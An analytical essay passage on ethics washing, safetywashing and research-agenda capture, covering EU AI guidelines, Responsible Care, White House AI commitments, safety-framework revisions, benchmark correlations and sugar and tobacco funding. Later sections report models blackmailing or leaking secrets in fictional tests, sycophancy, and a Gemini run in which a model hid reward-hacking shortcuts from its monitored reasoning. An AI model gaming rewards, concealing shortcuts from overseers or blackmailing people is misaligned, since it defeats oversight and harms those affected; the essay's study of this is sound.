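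Klöver and Fanta describe in *No red lines* how the guidelines changed. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to drop the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version, which refers to "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh and document.

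Twenty-three of the experts came from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM, and three more from industry associations, so industry had half the seats. Four members were specialists in ethics. Metzinger also disliked a change that academics, not industry, had pushed for. He and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people. It was cut to a footnote after the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed.

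In an op-ed that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces in part, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group didn't use, agreed with both judgments in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

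There is some direct evidence that the guidelines delayed work on legislation. The same experts were supposed to advise the Commission on legislation, but that work stopped in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta point out that the pause suited the technology companies. The Commission still proposed the binding AI Act in 2021. The final act bans some kinds of social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by the police and requires chatbots to reveal that they are machines. Versions of several red lines therefore became law, although the act doesn't cover military weapons. The guidelines may have delayed regulation by some months, but they didn't prevent it.

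In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) warns critics not to dismiss ethics itself because they are tired of ethics washing. Some, she argues, have begun to treat moral philosophy as a communications strategy, a rival to political organising, or an ivory-tower pastime. She sees it as a method of inquiry that helps people compare policies, including corporate self-regulation.

She is right that critics of ethics washing need ethics themselves. Anyone who says a safeguard is inadequate, or that a risk falls on the wrong people, is making a moral claim and may have to defend it. Metzinger doesn't make the mistake she describes, because he wanted both binding rules and for universities to take over the ethical debate. Her warning applies better to people who assume every ethicist at a technology company is a publicist, and so have no way to recognise an office that does stop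 a harmful product. Harcourt adds that blaming AI can be a way of flattering ourselves. Shops were ordering cashiers to smile at customers long before chatbots commiserated with users.

### A chemical industry pledge without penalties

The chemical industry has a longer record than AI, and it provides some evidence on whether companies keep voluntary promises when nobody can punish them. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

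The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but they decided by how much and could comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

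King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested two opposing predictions about an industry programme that had no penalties. One was that members would behave better because of embarrassment in front of other chief executives, shared values and the exchange of good methods. The other was that the programme would attract heavy polluters seeking protection from criticism, and that members would make less effort once they had that protection.

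The test used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

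Firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster, while members continued at roughly their earlier rate. Over the whole period the industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction that Responsible Care did not cause.

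The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox used a method that controls for all fixed differences between firms. That method relies mainly on data from the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it might miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it had slowed it down.

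Later research strengthened the criticism on pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't, the study used facts such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. It estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of lost progress.

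The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that participation prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, but both estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents.

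One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine pollution. A company that already wants to avoid a harm may need only good advice, which a voluntary programme can supply. If this is right, voluntary pledges in AI should work better at preventing an agent from deleting a customer's files than at preventing harms that fall mainly on strangers.

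### Adding inspectors

The obvious remedy is to have outsiders check. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie, a representative of the programme, answered its critics by saying that "a modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. From 2005 the programme required members to get third-party certification. King himself wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry had responded constructively to the research and that the changes seemed to have helped.

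Direct tests of certification have been disappointing. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. The reason may be that inspectors confirmed that a company had a system for managing waste, for example, without confirming that it had reduced its waste.

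King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which by one detailed account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute dealt with fewer companies than Responsible Care did, and they competed less because the government regulated their business. It also had the backing of a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator has comparable power over them.

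### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to have people look for flaws in their models by attacking them, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

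In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Companies | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
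| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards. The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92%, but half of them met this commitment by default because they had no models that produced either.

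The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. On one indicator, Wang and colleagues gave credit if a company named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. OpenAI and Anthropic missed it despite having the two highest overall scores.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. A high score can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

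The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members before and after the programme began, but Wang and colleagues had data only on signatories, from a single date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies, but this may only be because the largest developers were already doing and publishing more. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them and require each company to report its progress, for example after six months.

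The companies had said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. As President Biden prepared to leave office, only some of the 16 companies explicitly said they would stick to them, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. In September 2026, six companies signed new voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which this time provides for outside auditors.

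### Rewriting the safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are more specific than the 2023 commitments. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 12 published frameworks, which found that nine set out conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development.

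Companies have rewritten these documents several times, and they should when they learn that a different rule would protect people better. Suppose a framework requires extra security for any model that passes a certain biology exam, and the company discovers that students can pass the exam without learning anything dangerous. The company should change the exam. But if the company raises the pass mark in the week its new model would have reached the old one, and offers no new evidence, it has abandoned a promise. Most real revisions are harder to classify, and judging them requires looking at the timing, the evidence and what replaced the old rule.

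Some revisions add protection, such as the threshold Google DeepMind added in September 2025 for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Others loosen a commitment, and the companies mainly cite competition as the reason. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

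This reasoning relies on the idea of marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people can already do with other models. It is sound for a single decision, since restricting a model protects few people if hackers can already use an equally capable one with no safeguards. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful of them sets the standard for all. Anterola and colleagues warn of such a race to the bottom, and point out that outsiders may not notice it because the frameworks are so hard to compare. For example, a model might reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking, which depends on what the model can do, without reaching Google DeepMind's, which depends on how much extra harm to expect.

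Anthropic made the biggest retreat. In its first framework, in 2023, it committed to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In Version 3.0, in February 2026, it no longer makes that commitment unconditionally. The company now describes safety as "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on several developers. Google DeepMind likewise says its framework can protect society only if other companies provide similar protection.

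The argument has some merit, since a company that stops alone may lose ground to less careful ones. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is useful mainly if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. Anthropic could fairly say that it had expected governments or rivals to adopt similar rules and that they hadn't, but that would be new information about politics, not about how dangerous the models are. By the test above, this looks more like an abandoned promise than a justified revision, though the company was open about the change and gave a reason.

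Version 3.0 also dropped cyberattacks from its list of categories. The previous version had said that models able to automate sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 removed the category without settling the question. Anthropic broke no specific promise, because it had never set a threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that the company still tests its models for these abilities, but that the framework no longer commits it to any safeguards if the models do well on those tests. Anthropic may add safeguards anyway, but outsiders can't hold it to them.

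Ethics washing is a gap between claims and conduct, so a company can end it by claiming less. Withdrawing a promise it wouldn't have fully kept makes the company more honest and lets people know they can't rely on that promise. They may still be worse off if the company would have kept the promise in some cases, or if the promise had put pressure on other companies to match it. Anterola and colleagues propose limiting such withdrawals by setting minimum thresholds that apply to every developer and that auditors can check, although they found too little evidence to set one for biological weapons.

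California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The law doesn't define a good justification, so a company might comply by citing what its competitors do.

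## Capability gains presented as safety gains

Safetywashing means presenting general gains in capability as progress in safety. It can mislead people even when a company keeps all its promises about safety, because the number the company reports may measure something else. Suppose a company trains a larger model that is better at answering questions of every kind, including 200 about medical myths, and then announces that the model is 15% more truthful. The figure is accurate, and the people who publish it may sincerely regard it as a safety result, but the company would have got the same figure if it had only wanted a more capable product.

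Ethics washing is a gap between an organisation's ethical claims and its conduct, so investigators look at what the organisation did. To identify safetywashing, they have to examine what a safety test measures, and they may find that nobody lied or broke a promise.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use statistics to try to detect safetywashing, the presentation of capability gains as safety gains. They want safety research to produce "differential" progress, meaning technical improvements that help safety more than they help a system's other properties. They blame safetywashing partly on corporate publicity and partly on researchers who describe ordinary work as safety work to win grants. They also think people tend to count a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it, even if the same paper would pass for capability research had another team written it.

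### From a table of scores to a correlation

The method of Ren and colleagues has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics, reading and common sense. Each row of the table is a model and each column is a benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others.
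3. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of the columns along which the models differ most. A model's value on this combination is its capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark on which higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

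An invented example with five models and two capability tests shows how this works. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance | Ignorance of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −1.5 | 31 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.5 | 38 | 60 | 66 |
| C | 40 | 40 | −1.0 | 44 | 55 | 71 |
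| D | 50 | 70 | 1.0 | 52 | 40 | 52 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 2.0 | 63 | 75 | 45 |
| Correlation with capability score | | | | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

Both capability tests have a standard deviation of 14.1. Model A scores 20 points below the average in maths and 10 below in reading, so its rescaled scores are −1.41 and −0.71. Because there are only two tests and their scores tend to rise together, the first principal component weights them equally, at 0.71 each, and A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41 − 0.71) = −1.5.

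The models rank the same on truthfulness as on capability, except that B and C swap places. A company that replaced model D with model E could announce an 11-point gain in truthfulness that anyone who had seen the maths scores would have expected. In this table, jailbreak resistance is almost unrelated to capability, and the more capable models always know more about weapons.

The study compared scores on 12 capability benchmarks for 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which have learned only to predict text. The first principal component accounted for 71% of the variation in scores among the chat models and 78% among the base models, so a single number per model captured most of the differences in their scores.

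### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
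| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

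For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. TruthfulQA was therefore at least as good a guide to general ability as a typical capability benchmark. More capable models were also more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

The way a test is scored can decide the result. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. A common measure called the Brier score squares the gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better. For a model that always claims confidence c and is right with frequency p, the average is

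(c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but reports 99% confidence gets about 0.10, which is better, even though it is overconfident and the weaker model isn't. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score. When they kept only the calibration term, the correlation was 0.20.

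They also give an example of a company using a benchmark this way. BBQ, a test of social bias, contains ambiguous questions and a comparison set in which the passage supplies the answer. Scores on the comparison set correlated with capability at 0.77. BBQ's creators had presented that set only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported higher scores on it as a safety result.

Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that alignment theory, the tradition of reasoning from distant risks back to research problems, is counterproductive. Their alignment results come from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure whether people or other models like a chatbot's answers. Neither tests whether a model stays within its designers' limits when it could gain by ignoring them. They also left out research on transparency and on hidden backdoors in models, which lacked established benchmarks, so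 their figure of "around half" describes the available tests, not the whole field.

### What newer studies find

The models in that study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now far behind the frontier, so its figures are out of date, but the first step of its method still works. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component explained 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores.

Researchers also now treat some of the old safety benchmarks as measures of capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models make dangerous choices when they act as agents, used Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general capability. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between those ratings and safety. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was meant to help researchers learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang,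 Han and colleagues, 2026) used it as a test of knowledge.

The largest follow-up broadly supports the original warning. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. Models that did well on them tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, which penalise refusing harmless requests. The results held for models from both before and after October 2024.

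BBQ's accuracy score appears to measure reasoning more than bias. One question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, the accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models.

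The same study found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, tended to rank models similarly, and that a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Most of the capability tests in the 2024 study had fixed answers, as did TruthfulQA and ETHICS, so format may have inflated some of the correlations. It can't explain all of them, because MT-Bench, which uses free-form answers graded by another model, still had a correlation of 0.79.

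Results for AI agents are less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. More knowledgeable models were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. That correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group from 21 models to 40. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among the first seven models also disappeared when they tested 18. A quarter of random seven-model groups drawn from those 18 showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a study of a few models can easily find a pattern that isn't there.

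Safety may not be a single quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and concluded that the tests measured three separate abilities. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation, compared with 77% for three. A company could therefore truthfully report an improvement in one kind of safety without having improved the others.

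### Is effort on these benchmarks wasted?

Ren and colleagues conclude from the strong correlations that people who want to reduce risk should work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, because larger models will do better on the correlated tests anyway. A team that spends a year raising its model's TruthfulQA score may achieve only a gain that the next model would have made without that work. Customers who see only the score will still reward the team, which is the incentive problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

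A correlation across past models can't establish this by itself, because the companies with the most capable models may also have done the most safety work, and that work might have raised the models' scores. Base models provide a partial check, since companies usually do most of their safety training after the base model is built. Among base models, the correlation with capability was 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.64 for MT-Bench, compared with 0.81 and 0.79 for chat models. Safety training is therefore unlikely to explain most of the pattern, though it may explain some of it.

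The developer's influence is easier to see in recent tests of attacks. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on general knowledge, with a correlation of −0.47, but this shrank to −0.03 once the researchers removed the average for each model and each language. Some models did better on both measures, possibly because their developers also worked harder on safety. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them.

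Rankings can also hide progress that all models share. In the invented table, a training method that added 20 points to every model's truthfulness score would leave the correlation at 0.9. A better test is to apply a method to one model and see whether its safety score rises while its capability stays the same. If so, the method was worth developing, even if the benchmark closely tracks capability across models.

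Ren and colleagues know about this test but don't trust researchers to keep using it. Early studies of image recognition on blurred or noisy pictures used measures that adjusted for general ability, but later studies gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that separate safety from capability by design, as the calibration term does.

Another objection is that a benchmark can measure a real hazard even if scores on it rise with capability. A made-up drug dose can kill a patient, even if larger models produce fewer such errors. This is a good reply to the claim that TruthfulQA is a fake safety test. But it doesn't show that fixing the problem requires safety researchers, because companies already have commercial reasons to want accurate models.

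Users benefit from a safety improvement whichever team produced it, but if capability work would have produced it anyway, that is a reason to spend the safety budget elsewhere. The main exception is when safety work would bring the improvement sooner. If hospitals are adopting models now, a method that makes them reliable two years earlier could save many lives. Capability gains that improve safety in one respect may also make models more dangerous in another. In the 2024 results, the models that avoided more misconceptions also tended to have more knowledge about making biological weapons.

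The worry that safety effort is misallocated is strongest for work that a company would have done anyway to sell a better product. It fails where a controlled comparison shows that safety work caused the safety gain, or where the gain would have come too late without that work.

### Better scores without better behaviour

A benchmark whose scores don't correlate with capability can also be misleading. Random marks, for example, would have a correlation near zero. R-Judge tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. Its headline score combines how many unsafe cases a model catches with how often its warnings are right. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, better than five of the 21 models they tested.

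Developers can also train a model in ways that improve its score on a safety metric more than the behaviour the metric is meant to measure. Anthropic and Google each published an example in 2026.

In Anthropic's work on fictional dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. With nearly three times as much of this training, the rate of misbehaviour on the test fell to about 1%.

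The researchers think the original problem was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar role, Claude seemed to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model can thus behave well in the situations its developers trained it on but badly in ones that differ in ways they hadn't thought important.

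Google's example concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to check for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly. In one small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

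If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end. A developer who read only the notes would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the notes, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google did not use the run in any model it released.

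Neither case is safetywashing in the strict sense, because the misleading number didn't come from greater capability. Both companies explained what was wrong with the number instead of presenting it as progress. Outsiders learned about the problem because each company had a second measure and chose to publish it.

### Terms from safety engineering

Words, like numbers, can create a false impression of safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism" for taking terms from the engineering of power stations, aircraft and weapons and giving them weaker meanings. Their main concern is military use, where an official might approve an AI system because its paperwork contains familiar terms.

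| Term | Traditional meaning | Meaning in AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from intolerable risk of harm | Making a model follow human intentions, or limiting its dangerous capabilities |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting | A way to set targets, or a broad claim that a model won't cause catastrophe |
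| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one | Prompting a model to find harmful answers |

The change in the meaning of "safety case" matters most. In older industries, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers must then show that a system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, suggested that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, and should aim for 0.1. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set a target, when a safety case is meant to prove that a system meets one. They add that AI companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, although Starr thought this decision belonged to the public and its representatives in a democracy.

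They also reject testing a model's safety without specifying its use. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies every kind of vehicle with one test. By the same reasoning, a good score on a set of puzzles is little evidence of whether a model should help choose military targets.

People who think the older methods don't fit general-purpose models can reply that these methods assume a known use. A chatbot's users invent new uses every day, so its developer can't list every setting in advance. Failure rates are also hard to establish. At the strictest level that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. To be 95% confident of meeting that standard, a tester would need about 30,000 typical trials without a failure. Even then, the tester would know little about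 how the system performs against an attacker who searches for the one prompt that works. Unlike a valve, a model may also recognise that it is being tested, and some failures may depend on this.

Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative. This criticism is less convincing now that researchers have measured models misbehaving in tests. In Wang and colleagues' fictional scenarios, one model blackmailed someone or leaked secrets in 85% of its decisions. Google measured a model learning to take shortcuts silently. Developers need a way to test for such behaviour before they know how customers will use a model, and a traditional safety case doesn't provide one.

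The traditional standard for a safety case still suits any specific deployment. An army that buys a model to help identify targets knows who will use it, where, and how many errors it will accept, so it can demand a safety case that meets that standard. The developer's general tests might supply some of the evidence, but not all of it. A company that uses the term "safety case" for a model with no fixed purpose should state which failures its argument covers and how often it expects them, or admit that it doesn't know.

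## How funders shape research agendas

Agenda capture occurs when a funder, to suit its own interests, changes which questions researchers ask. The resulting research can mislead people even when every study is accurate, because important questions may go unstudied. Suppose a factory pays for ten careful studies of how traffic and wood stoves pollute a town's air. All ten may be right, but residents still won't know how the factory affects their lungs.

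### Bias, specialisation and agenda capture

When a funder biases results, for example by hiding a failed drug trial, other scientists can catch the wrong answer by repeating the work. They can't catch agenda capture this way, or through peer review, in which experts check a paper before publication, because a question that was never studied has no paper to check.

Specialisation is usually harmless. A company that makes brakes can study only brakes if somebody else studies tyres. To establish agenda capture, a critic must show three things, much like the conditions Carpenter and Moss set for regulatory capture: that the public needed an answer to some question, that researchers neglected it, and that the funder's actions helped cause the neglect.

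A funder can shift a field's research agenda without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 scientists study a disease, half of them looking at diet and half at genes, and each writes one paper a year. A food company then gives grants to 25 of the gene researchers, who can now write three papers a year each. The field still produces 50 papers a year on diet but now produces 100 on genes. A student choosing a subject, or an official reading the journals, will see a field that is mostly about genes.

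### Sugar and the National Caries Program

In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to wipe out tooth decay within a decade. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reconstructs how the sugar industry tried to influence the programme, using 319 documents from the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who advised the industry's research foundation from 1959 until his death in 1971.

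The industry knew that sugar damaged teeth. In its 1950 annual report, the foundation accepted the evidence for this and said it wanted to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". By the 1960s the government's plans had become a threat to the industry. Scientists at the institute had singled out a species of bacteria that uses sucrose, or table sugar, to stick to teeth. Another scientist there, Robert Stephan, was developing animal tests to find out which common foods caused the most decay.

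The industry responded in several ways:

1. It paid for research on other remedies. From 1967 to 1970 the foundation gave $12,000 to a British project on a vaccine against decay and an enzyme to break up plaque. Chocolate and confectionery makers provided most of the project's budget of $120,000 a year. Government scientists had already tried a vaccine on hamsters, and it had failed.
2. It got to know the people in charge. In October 1969 the foundation held its own expert panel on tooth decay. Eight of the nine members of the committee that was choosing the government's research priorities sat on it. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had done some of the research that incriminated sucrose.
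3. It wrote a list of priorities. Late in 1969 the foundation sent the institute a report on which research to pursue.

The National Caries Program published its first call for research in 1971. Kearns and her colleagues compared the call with the foundation's report line by line and found that 78% of the report reappeared in the call. Of the 274 lines in which the government described its priorities, 110 (40%) matched the industry's text. About a third of those were word-for-word copies, and the rest were close paraphrases.

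The call left out a standard test of which foods cause decay. The foundation's own panel had recommended studying this, but the foundation didn't include it among its main approaches. In March 1970, a year before the call appeared, scientists at a government workshop reviewed 12 possible methods and agreed that they needed a quick one. Basil Bibby, who had served on the government's committee, later recalled that the institute approved only "one or two small research grants" on the subject, compared with hundreds of generous awards for other work.

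The institute didn't start developing a standard test until 1977. In 1978 another agency proposed limits on advertising decay-causing foods to children, and in 1980 health officials proposed banning such foods from schools. Both plans failed, mainly because of industry lobbying but partly because there was no accepted test. The enzyme didn't work in human trials, but fluoride applied to the teeth and protective sealants did, and tooth decay in children fell by more than 30% during the 1970s.

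These documents are unusually good evidence of what the industry wanted, but weaker evidence that it caused the outcome. In September 1969, before the industry's panel met, the institute's scientific director told a sugar industry symposium that cutting sugar consumption was impractical as a public health measure. The institute was also already working on the enzyme with a drug company. Officials may have copied the industry's text because they agreed with it. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a later history, goes too far in claiming that the industry essentially "ghost-wrote" much of the programme's agenda, because 60% of the lines had no counterpart in the industry's report.

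The omission of the food test is more suspicious, because both the industry's panel and the government's workshop had favoured work on it. But nobody has found a record of who left it out or why. Kearns and colleagues had only one adviser's files and could not interview the people involved.

### The tobacco industry's research council

American cigarette companies founded a similar body in 1954, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, and hired the sugar foundation's first scientific director to help run it. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), distinguished scientists sat on the council's advisory board, but lawyers usually decided which projects to fund. The lawyers rejected proposals based on the premise that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They funded research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds, and on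 the basic biology of cancer.

By 1986 the council had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. The research was still useful to the tobacco companies. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, for example, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported. The public learned the companies' real motives only when lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents.

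### Technology money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that large technology companies now influence universities in similar ways. They looked up 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and could establish the funding of 149. Of those, 77 (52%) had received money from a large technology company at some point. Depending on the other 118, the share among all 267 could be from 29% to 73%. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 32 of the 33 whose history they could establish had some financial tie to such a company, counting student funding and past jobs.

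Some academics who read early drafts of Abdalla and Abdalla's paper objected that peer review would protect research from funders' influence. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that medicine had peer review too, and it didn't solve the problem of tobacco industry influence. They are right, because reviewers can't ask for a study that nobody proposed.

Other criticisms are harder to answer, and Abdalla and Abdalla raise several themselves. They admit they chose tobacco partly to provoke a gut reaction against industry money. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and their harms are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. The four universities are also richer and better connected than most. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim to have proved that the companies intend to influence academics.

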